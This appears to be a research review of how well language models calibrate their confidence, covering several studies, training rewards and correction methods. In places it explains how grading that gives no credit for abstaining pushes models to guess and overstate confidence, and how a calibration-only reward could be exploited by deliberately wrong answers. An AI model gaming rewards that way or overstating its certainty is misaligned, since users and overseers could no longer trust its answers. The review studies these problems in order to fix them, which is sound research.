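For some questions, 50% is close to the best anyone can do. In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, Aggarwal (2026) asked twelve models whether a share price would be higher in ten trading days. If public information showed that it would, traders would buy now, and today's price would rise until the advantage disappeared. Aggarwal used 40 cases, all dated after the models' training data ended, and the price rose in half of them.

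The prompt made the model an analyst's assistant that could give the client its "best directional probabilistic call", search the web, or decline because the outcome was "genuinely unpredictable". Aggarwal counted the first option as commitment. The full panel of evidence contained technical indicators, which traders compute from past prices and trading volumes, and a label for the state of the market.

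| What the model saw | Commitment |
|---|---|
| The question only | 6.5% |
| The current price and the price ten periods earlier | 14.8% |
| A full panel of indicators | 54.0% |
| A full panel for a different company | 3.5% |

The models could read the panels. In a related experiment on cryptocurrencies, sport and weather, they made one error in 859 answers to questions that a panel did settle, such as whether an indicator was above 42.6. On the experiment's unpredictable questions, the rate at which models committed to an answer when given the most evidence ranged from 0% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 100% for GPT-5.4. The weather results are the weakest, because those panels included a computer model's rain forecast, which has some skill even ten days ahead.

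The models' forecasts of share prices had a Brier score of 0.281, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying 50%. When the models gave a 55% to 65% chance of a rise, the price rose 35% of the time, and when they gave 35% to 45%, it rose 67% of the time. The average stated probability was 49.1%, close to the true rate of 50.6%, so comparing only the averages would not have revealed the problem.

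These figures also complicate the claim that the questions were provably unpredictable. Only about 36% of the calls that favoured a direction were right, so the opposite calls would mostly have been right. Balancing the outcomes guarantees only that always saying "higher" is right half the time. The models mostly followed recent trends and agreed with one another 90% of the time, so their low accuracy is probably due to trends that happened to reverse in this sample. The 257 calls come from only 40 cases, and nothing suggests that anyone could have predicted the reversals.

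### Saying about 50% and answering anyway

The models committed far more often with the full panel, but the probabilities they stated were still close to 50%. The average distance from 50% was 4.7 points with the question alone and 7.7 points with the full panel. If Aggarwal had counted only calls at least 15 points from 50%, the commitment rate with the full panel would have been 7.5% instead of 54.0%, so about six in seven of the calls were between 35% and 65%. Most of the models that "committed" had stopped declining but were still unsure.

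Aggarwal concludes that the models can classify these questions as unpredictable but do not apply that classification when deciding whether to answer. The best evidence comes from a version of the prompt in which the models had to classify each question before acting. With the full panel, they called it unpredictable 90% of the time, and they almost never committed when they did. Overall commitment fell to 10.2%. An instruction of similar length to "be thorough and diligent" reduced it only to 47.6%, so the extra text alone does not explain the drop. But the classification step may also have hinted at the expected answer. In pilot runs, just adding an explicit "unknowable" option suppressed the effect.

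The claim that belief hardly moved is less well supported. The prompt requested a probability only from models that chose to answer, and when they were given the question alone, only about 30 replies included one. The comparison is therefore between those replies and 257 others, and the beliefs of the models that declined are unknown. In another experiment, seven models were asked about cryptocurrency prices and rated their own predictive edge.

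| Indicators shown | Commitment | Average self-rated edge | Average distance of calls from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 2.0 | No calls |
| 2 | 5.4% | 3.1 | 3.5 points |
| 4 | 32.1% | 9.2 | 6.4 points |
| 7 | 50.0% | 14.1 | 7.0 points |

The models rated their edge seven times as high with seven indicators as with none. So they did report some advantage with more indicators, though a small one, and the gap between belief and action is narrower than the share-price results suggest. Asking for a probability on every question, including those a model declines, would measure the gap properly.

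Other work also finds that models don't always act on what they know about themselves. *MIRROR* (2026) found that models that could judge their own abilities better than chance still failed to act on that judgement in 56.2% of cases in their weak subjects. In medicine, the same failure can lead to premature closure.

### When to answer at 50%

Whether a model should answer at 50% depends on what happens if it is right or wrong. Suppose a right answer gains G, a wrong one loses L, and declining gains and loses nothing. With a probability p of being right, answering is worthwhile on average if

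p × G > (1 − p) × L

or, equivalently, if p is greater than L / (G + L).

| Situation | Gain if right | Loss if wrong | Average result at 50% | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quiz with no penalty for errors | 1 point | 0 | +0.5 points | Above 0% |
| An even bet of €100 | €100 | €100 | €0 | Above 50% |
| The same bet with €10 in fees | €90 | €110 | −€10 | Above 55% |

A model can consistently give a probability of 50% and still guess on the quiz, but recommending the bet with fees at 50% is bad advice. Sometimes declining is impossible. For example, an importer who owes a supplier dollars in ten days has to buy them now or later, and at 50% neither choice is better on average. Picking one is reasonable and does not imply any knowledge of the exchange rate.

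Aggarwal's prompt did not specify any gains or losses. "About 50%" is an accurate answer to the client's question, so counting it as a failure is harsh. The small departures from 50% are more worrying because fees can make them matter. A client who believed a stated 60% chance of a rise would expect to make €10 per bet after fees. Those prices actually rose 35% of the time, so the client would lose about €39 per bet.

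A model that can't tell what the client will do with the answer could say that the chance is about 50% and that no analysis would improve that estimate. The prompt listed these as separate options, although they are compatible.

### Panels of false numbers

To test whether the models were responding to the information in the panels, Aggarwal replaced it with false values that came from the same asset at another date and were consistent with each other. The same twelve models saw 24 events in four versions.

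| Panel | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Short panel, true | 24.5% |
| Full panel, true | 37.6% |
| Full panel with six false indicators | 38.3% |
| Full panel with every number false | 36.8% |

The paper sometimes describes the first version as having no panel, but according to its methods section, that version showed prices and two indicators, so the comparison is between a little evidence and a lot.

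Even a careful reader could not have told that the numbers were false, but the models didn't need to detect this to respond correctly, because true indicators don't settle the question either. The models committed to an answer just as often when the indicators were true. They almost stopped committing when the panel was clearly irrelevant because it belonged to another company, so they were not answering just because the prompt contained numbers.

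The paper also makes the stronger claim that the models were responding to the form of the evidence and not its content, since they committed as readily with false panels as with true ones. The objection does succeed against this claim, because a reader who believed the numbers and reasoned carefully from them would also treat both panels alike. One model had evidently read the content, since it justified its call by citing Bitcoin's "confirmed downtrend" and naming false indicators. A better test would check whether the direction of the calls followed the false numbers.

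Individual models also differed widely from these averages. Four of the twelve never committed on any of these panels, although most of one model's replies were unreadable, and three nearly always committed. Most of the increase came from three Claude models, which together committed on 1.4% of the short panels and 40.3% of the full ones, whether every number was true or every number was false. The most susceptible models differed between experiments. Claude Haiku 4.5 committed on 46% of the full panels with true numbers here, but on none of the questions about cryptocurrencies, sport and weather. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rates were 12.5% and 86%.

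### "You learned" and "someone said"

The wording around a piece of evidence also affects how much a model's probability changes. Jhang (2026) tested this in *Hearsay or Fact?* with 240 everyday situations. Each came with a statement to judge, one new fact that made the statement more likely, and one that made it less likely. For example, if the ground is wet and people are carrying umbrellas, it has probably rained, but news of a water-splashing festival nearby should make rain less likely.

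Jhang introduced the fact either with "Here is something else you learned" or with "Someone said that". The models gave either one probability or five weighted estimates, which Jhang averaged. Each request was a separate conversation, so a model had no access to its earlier numbers. The study covered 15 set-ups, some of which used only half the situations.

Movement is half the difference between the probability after the supporting fact and the probability after the opposing one. If those are 80% and 30%, the movement is 25 points. The table also shows how often models gave extreme probabilities (at most 5% or at least 95%).

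| Model | Movement, "you learned" | Movement, "someone said" | Movement, five estimates | Extreme, one estimate | Extreme, five estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.3 | 19.9 | 22.8 | 25% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22.0 | 18.9 | 22.5 | 24% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 28.3 | 24.2 | 24.6 | 32% | 23% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 17.6 | 16.7 | 15.3 | 14% | 4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.6 | 16.6 | 10.7 | 30% | 4% |
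| OLMo-2 7B | 20.0 | 15.2 | 6.3 | 42% | 5% |

In 13 of the 15 set-ups, "someone said" reduced the change in probability by a statistically reliable 2.0 to 8.9 points. Some reduction is rational because the speaker may be wrong. Suppose learning about the festival would lower the probability of rain from 80% to 50%, and a stranger's report has a 75% chance of being true. If a false report would leave the probability at about 80%, the new probability should be 0.75 × 50% + 0.25 × 80%, or 57.5%. The data don't include a correct size for each change, so they cannot show whether the models discounted hearsay too much or too little.

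When an opposing fact was presented as something someone said, GPT-6.1 Sol lowered its probability by 16.5 points instead of 24.7. The same change in wording made less difference for supporting facts, which raised its probability by 23.3 points instead of 25.9. OLMo-2 showed the reverse pattern. The change reduced its response to supporting facts from 14.4 points to 4.7 but did not affect its response to opposing ones.

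Probabilities also moved in the wrong direction slightly more often after "someone said". For GPT-6.1 Sol, this happened in 12% of cases, up from 9%. Jhang takes this as a sign that hearsay does more than weaken the evidence. Random variation could explain part of the increase, because noise reverses a smaller expected change more easily. Qwen3-8B's answers differed by almost 10 points on average when it received the same prompt twice.

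Asking for five estimates made extreme probabilities rarer in every model. It also reduced how much the two small models responded to the evidence, by 43% in Qwen3-8B and 68% in OLMo-2, while the larger models' response fell little or not at all. Counting extreme answers would not reveal this reduction.

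## Training and correcting models to state calibrated confidence

A prompt can change the confidence a model reports, but many of the model's habits come from its training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. Post-training then turns the resulting base model into an assistant, often by reinforcement learning. Developers can make the reward depend on confidence as well as correctness. They can also correct the model's confidence after training, without changing the model itself.

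### History: 2022 and 2023

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) ran the first large study, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, on base models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters. They measured the token probabilities of the option letters in multiple-choice questions. The largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of subjects, and calibration improved with size. Calibration got worse when "none of the above" replaced one of the options, because even the largest model chose it too rarely.

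Kadavath and colleagues also looked briefly at a model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the replies that people prefer, and found that its token probabilities were badly miscalibrated. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed the same change in a more capable model. On part of the MMLU exam set, the base version of GPT-4 was highly calibrated, and post-training made its calibration significantly worse.

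Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) found in *Just Ask for Calibration* that post-trained models could often achieve better calibration by stating their confidence. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) for two of the five models they tested.

| Model and questions | Sampling agreement | Stated, one answer | Stated, best of four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, trivia | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
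| GPT-4, science | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| GPT-4, common misconceptions | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.198 |
| Claude 1, trivia | 0.074 | 0.049 | 0.075 |
| Claude 1, science | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.151 |
| Claude 1, common misconceptions | 0.432 | 0.440 | 0.372 |

Most of the models in this study did not expose their token probabilities, so Tian and colleagues estimated them from ten sampled answers. People often cite the study as evidence that stated confidence is better than token probability, but for those models it compared stated confidence with sampling agreement. On the two harder sets, asking GPT-4 for four guesses helped more than switching from sampling agreement to a single stated number.

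### What later work confirmed and changed

The 2023 ranking of the measures does not hold in general. When Terranova and colleagues compared 23 open models, token probability was the best calibrated measure and stated numbers were the worst.

The finding that base models are well calibrated has held up, and it extends beyond multiple choice. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) ran more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They sampled 50 answers per question, grouped them by meaning, and measured how often they agreed. Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated. Unlike in the 2022 study, small models were as well calibrated as large ones.

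Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation starts from the fact that pretraining uses the logarithmic score, which is proper. Suppose a model gives its favourite answer 70% on questions where that answer is right 60% of the time. Moving ten points to the other answers would improve its average score by about 0.03 bits per question, and long training would probably make such an easy improvement. But because a model writes one token at a time, the improvement requires it to predict, before the first word, how likely it is to end up giving its favourite answer. Nakkiran and colleagues fully prove only one of the three steps in this argument, and support the other two with experiments and weaker theorems.

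The theory correctly predicted that written reasoning can make a model miscalibrated, because the model usually cannot predict its final answer before it reasons. On school arithmetic problems, base models that reasoned before answering were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but it made up a much smaller share of their sampled answers.

The theory also gives no reason to expect calibration after training on anything other than a proper score. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B. The base version and one trained to imitate example replies were better calibrated than one that was also trained on people's or models' preferences between pairs of replies.

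In the late parcel example, a reward for correct answers alone can cause this. Always answering "customs" is right more often than varying the answer in proportion to the posterior, so the reward pushes the probability of writing "customs" towards 100%, even though the probability that customs has the parcel is still 50%. The model is right more often, but its token probability and sampling agreement no longer reflect how uncertain the answer is.

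Further imitation training can partly restore calibration after reinforcement learning. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) took a Qwen3-4B model already trained with reinforcement learning and trained it further in several ways on the same data. Imitating correct examples restored good calibration, while more reinforcement learning reduced ECE only slightly, to 0.135.

*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found the opposite effect of post-training. Post-trained Qwen3 models of every size had lower ECE and higher AUROC than their base versions. Differences in how confidence is measured may explain part of the conflict. Base models are well calibrated in their token probabilities and sampling agreement, but they can be very bad at stating their confidence as a number. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025), the base version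 of Qwen2.5-7B had an ECE of 0.53 on one set of questions when asked to state its confidence. Post-training can improve the calibration of stated confidence while worsening that of the other two measures.

Post-training also doesn't seem to erase the base model's internal representation of its own uncertainty. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) identified a pattern of internal activity in base models that corresponds to confidence. Adding or subtracting that pattern in the post-trained versions changed their stated confidence in all three model families tested. The overconfidence may therefore arise when the model turns an internal signal into a number.

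### Why guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary grading teaches models to guess. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right scores p on average, so guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever the guess has any chance of being right.

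Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. The first abstains on the remaining 40. The second guesses, with a 10% chance of being right each time, and gets four right and 36 wrong. The second model ranks higher, with 64 points to 60. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, may give some, but less than it gives to a fair answer that contains false claims.

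A penalty for wrong answers changes the best strategy. To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, the grader deducts t / (1 − t) points for each error. The expected score of an answer is then

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

This is positive exactly when p is greater than t. It is the previous section's rule for when to answer, with a gain of 1 and the loss chosen to produce the desired threshold.

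| Threshold | Penalty for an error | Expected score of an answer with a 60% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | +0.6 |
| 50% | 1 | +0.2 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 |

(The paper gives the penalty for 75% as 2, but its formula gives 3.) With a penalty of 3, the model that guessed would score 64 − 108 = −44, and the one that abstained would still score 60.

Kalai and colleagues want mainstream benchmarks to state the confidence threshold for answering in each question's instructions. A model could then answer more freely at 50% than at 90%, and a researcher could check whether it does by comparing its errors at different thresholds. This tests whether the model acts on its confidence, which can't be determined from its stated confidence alone. In Aggarwal's share-price experiment, for example, some models stated probabilities near 50% and still made a prediction.

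The argument explains why models answer when they are unsure, but it doesn't fully explain why they state high confidence. A grader who looks only at the answer gives "customs, 50%" and "customs, 95%" the same score, which neither rewards nor corrects the exaggerated number. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense similarly argue that training will keep degrading calibration as long as evaluations don't measure it.

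### A reward that includes confidence

Damani and colleagues correct this by subtracting the Brier score from the usual reward. The model gives an answer and a confidence c. If o is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

o − (c − o)²

The training on full distributions described earlier applied this reward to the top answer. Suppose the answer is right with probability p. The first term is worth p on average. The expected Brier score, as shown earlier, is (c − p)² + p(1 − p). Subtracting it from p gives an expected reward of

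p² − (c − p)²

For any given answer, the model does best by setting c equal to p, which makes the second term zero. With a true probability of 0.6, stating 0.6 earns 0.36 on average. Stating 1 earns 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.20, and stating 0 earns nothing.

The formula also favors the most likely answer. A model that states the right confidence scores p², which is highest for that answer. In the parcel example, customs at 50% scores 0.25, the carrier at 30% scores 0.09, and the warehouse at 20% scores 0.04. The model cannot raise its score by choosing a less likely answer whose probability is easier to state.

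Without the reward for correctness, a model could score higher by deliberately giving a wrong answer. If the reward were only −(c − o)², where c is the stated confidence and o is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, an answer with an honest 60% confidence would score −0.24 on average. An answer that was certainly wrong, given with 0% confidence, would score 0, the highest possible score. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods that rewarded only calibration can be exploited this way.

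If the logarithmic score replaces the Brier score, a model can again score better by giving a deliberately wrong answer, even with the reward for correctness. Using natural logarithms, an honest answer at 60% confidence would earn 0.6 − 0.673 = −0.073 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer at 0% would earn 0. The Brier penalty works because it never exceeds 1, the value of a right answer. Other bounded proper scores also work if correctness has enough weight.

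### What the calibration reward achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with none, one or both of its two relevant paragraphs removed. They then tested the model on new HotpotQA questions and on six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other sets | ECE, other sets |
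|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, plus a second model that rates the answers | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The ordinary reward seems to have produced a model that was nearly always certain, since its accuracy and ECE add up to 1 in both pairs of columns and its AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance. Its ECE on HotpotQA was lower than the base model's only because it got more answers right. On the other sets, where accuracy hardly changed, its ECE rose.

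The calibration reward nearly eliminated expected calibration error (ECE) on familiar questions but lowered accuracy by about one point. On unfamiliar questions, it halved the ECE compared with the ordinary reward, but the result, 0.21, is still large. When the model gave several different answers to the same question, its confidences in them added up to about 100% on HotpotQA but more than 100% on other datasets.

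A separate model trained on mathematics gave similar results. The calibration reward lowered ECE on mathematics from 0.26 to 0.10 and left accuracy almost unchanged. Using a second model to rate the answers lowered ECE equally well and separated right answers from wrong ones better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67 for the calibration reward, but it requires training and running two large models instead of one.

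The model trained with the calibration reward also wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before giving a number, and that analysis might have caused the improvement. To test this, the researchers removed the analysis from that model and added it to the model trained with the ordinary reward.

| Reward | Analysis | ECE, HotpotQA | ECE, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | No | 0.37 | 0.46 |
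| Correctness only | Yes | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Correctness and calibration | No | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| Correctness and calibration | Yes | 0.03 | 0.21 |

Most of the improvement came from the reward, and asking a model to think about its uncertainty helped much less. This is consistent with the earlier finding that GPT-4.1 stayed overconfident when prompted to consider alternatives.

Well-calibrated confidence can also improve answers. When the model answered a question several times, weighting each answer by its stated confidence produced the right answer more often than a simple majority vote.

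This reward scores only one answer. Earlier sections covered rewards that score several answers and training on the guesses of an ideal Bayesian updater. *CALIBER* (2026) extends the method by rewarding calibrated confidence both before and after the model reasons. A reliable confidence estimate before reasoning could help decide whether a question is worth the computation.

### Training models to predict their own accuracy

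A low ECE after training doesn't show what the model has learned to detect. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, investigated this with ten small open models, which answered multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic without written reasoning. They defined a model's accuracy on a question as the probability it gave to the right option. They then trained a copy of each model to predict that number before seeing any answer, and tested the copy on topics left out of its training.

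Before training, the models' stated confidence was almost uncorrelated with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73. The first figure comes from numbers the models wrote, and the second from a small added component that reads their internal activity. The two are therefore not strictly comparable, but training clearly gave the researchers a useful signal.

They compared this signal with accuracy and consistency. Consistency measures how strongly a model concentrates its probability on one option, whether or not that option is right. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the entropy over the options to the maximum possible entropy. If a model gives one of four options 97% and the others 1% each, its consistency is 0.88. Its accuracy is 0.97 if the favoured option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong.

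After training, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence on arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). On medicine, where the test covered different specialities from the training data, its confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). The confidence of models trained on arithmetic also followed consistency more closely than accuracy when they were tested on science or medicine. Across all the test questions, confidence followed consistency more closely the further a question was from the training data.

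Yax and colleagues suggest that the models learn both to gauge how concentrated their own answers are and to recognize which kinds of question they tend to get right. They learn the first skill early and can apply it to any question. The second is more accurate but helps little with new subjects.

This explains how confident errors go undetected. The trained confidence is low when a model's probabilities are spread across the options. But when the model puts most of its probability on a wrong option, its probabilities look the same as they would if that option were right. On the medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B often gave the right option almost no probability, but its trained confidence never fell below 25%, and it was strongly overconfident on many of these questions.

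In an experiment by Yax and colleagues, this kind of training did not teach small models to detect such errors on new topics when they answered without reasoning. The researchers argue that a model may be unable to detect these errors itself, because it has access to its beliefs but not to the truth. The experiment doesn't establish this broader claim, and a model that reasons or looks something up might detect that its answer conflicts with other information it has.

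Kadavath and colleagues found the same difficulty with new topics in 2022. They trained a model to predict whether it could answer trivia questions, and its predictions were well calibrated on trivia but often poor on other tasks. Adding a passage-completion task and two others to the training lowered the model's Brier score on passage completion from 0.431 to 0.108. Broader training therefore helps, but partly because it leaves fewer questions unfamiliar. Most of the errors on new tasks were underconfident, so unfamiliar questions do not always make a trained model overconfident.

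### Temperature scaling

Researchers can also correct a finished model's probabilities without retraining it. The standard method is temperature scaling, which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found to be the simplest of the corrections it compared and often the most effective. It raises every probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results to sum to 1:

new p_j = p_j^(1/T) / Σ p_k^(1/T)

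A temperature T above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and one below 1 makes them more extreme. In the late parcel example, Response A gave customs a probability of 95%, which changes with T as follows.

| Explanation | Posterior | Response A | T = 2.5 | T = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customs is holding it | 50% | 95% | 68.3% | 50.9% |
| The carrier mislaid it | 30% | 3% | 17.1% | 25.5% |
| The warehouse never sent it | 20% | 2% | 14.6% | 23.5% |

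A temperature of 5 almost exactly corrects Response A's confidence in the customs explanation. But it makes the other two explanations nearly equal, although Response A had them in the right ratio of 3 to 2. Temperature scaling can therefore fix the calibration of the top answer without fixing the full distribution. It also never changes the order of the options, so it couldn't correct Response C, which ranks the warehouse above the carrier.

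To choose the temperature T, a researcher needs questions with known answers. The usual procedure, described in *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022), picks the temperature that gives the right answers the best average logarithmic score. Kadavath and colleagues found that T = 2.5 largely corrected their post-trained model's calibration on three different sets of questions. When Tian and colleagues applied the method to GPT-4's stated confidence, ECE fell from 0.201 to 0.084 on science questions but rose from 0.024 to 0.038 on trivia, where it was already low.

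The labelled questions used to fit a temperature have to resemble the new ones. In experiments by Michael and colleagues, models were overconfident by 25 points on law-school logic puzzles and underconfident by 12 on reading comprehension. A temperature fitted to the logic puzzles would lower confidence on both and make the underconfidence on reading comprehension worse. *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers* (Desai and Durrett, 2020) found that temperature scaling worked well for two older language models on data like their training data. On less similar data, the method that helped was label smoothing, which trains a model to leave some probability on the options marked wrong.

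A base model can sometimes replace labeled data, because its probabilities are often already well calibrated. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) uses a base model's confidence as a guide for correcting a post-trained model. The two models can come from different developers. For example, using the base version of Gemma 3 12B as the guide reduced GPT-4o's expected calibration error from 0.212 to 0.070. *BaseCal* (2026) also uses signals from a base model to correct confidence.

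None of these corrections separates confident right answers from equally confident wrong ones. If a model gives 97% to a right answer on one question and to a wrong answer on another, with the same probabilities for the other options, any temperature changes both 97% figures by the same amount.

### Comparing a model with other models

Asking a model the same question repeatedly can expose errors when its answers differ. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for one researcher's birthday, it gave three different dates, all wrong. If it had given the same wrong date each time, its sampling agreement would have been 100%, and repeating the question would not have exposed the error.

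*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's answers with those of other models. The method, developed mainly at MIT, calculates three quantities from how similar the answers are in meaning.

| Quantity | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty within the model | 1 − average similarity among its own answers |
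| Total uncertainty | 1 − average similarity between its answers and other models' answers |
| Uncertainty about the choice of model | Total uncertainty − uncertainty within the model |

Suppose a model always gives 1980 as someone's year of birth. One of four other models agrees, and the other three each give a different year. If identical answers score 1 and different answers score 0, the uncertainty within the model is 0. Its average similarity to the other models is 0.25, so total uncertainty is 0.75. All of this uncertainty comes from differences between models, so checking whether one model's samples agree would miss it.

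The researchers tested the method on ten tasks using five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, sampling ten answers per question for both methods. Where a model's answers were most consistent, the wrong ones differed more from other models' answers than the right ones did. Total uncertainty had a higher average AUROC than uncertainty within the model on every task. The gain was 0.15 on HotpotQA but small on school mathematics. On SimpleQA's difficult factual questions, AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

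The practical benefit was smaller than some of these gains suggest. When the models declined the 20% of HotpotQA questions with the highest uncertainty, accuracy on the rest was 69.2% with the new method and 66.2% with the old one. On trivia, the figures were 70.2% and 69.0%. Total uncertainty is also a score for ranking answers, not a probability, so a user who wants a calibrated percentage would still need labelled data to convert the score into one.

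The other models must be good enough to be worth consulting and different enough to make different mistakes. Hamidieh says in MIT EECS's *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models* that using models from different companies, the simplest solution, worked better than more complex ones. But companies train their models on much of the same text, and models that have learned the same falsehood will agree on it. Aggarwal's twelve models, for example, usually agreed on their share-price predictions, most of which were wrong.

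Like sampling agreement, the method counts different valid answers as uncertainty, as it would with the two headache drugs. Hamidieh and colleagues found that comparing models worked best on translation and on questions with one short answer, and worst on summaries, which models can write well in many ways.
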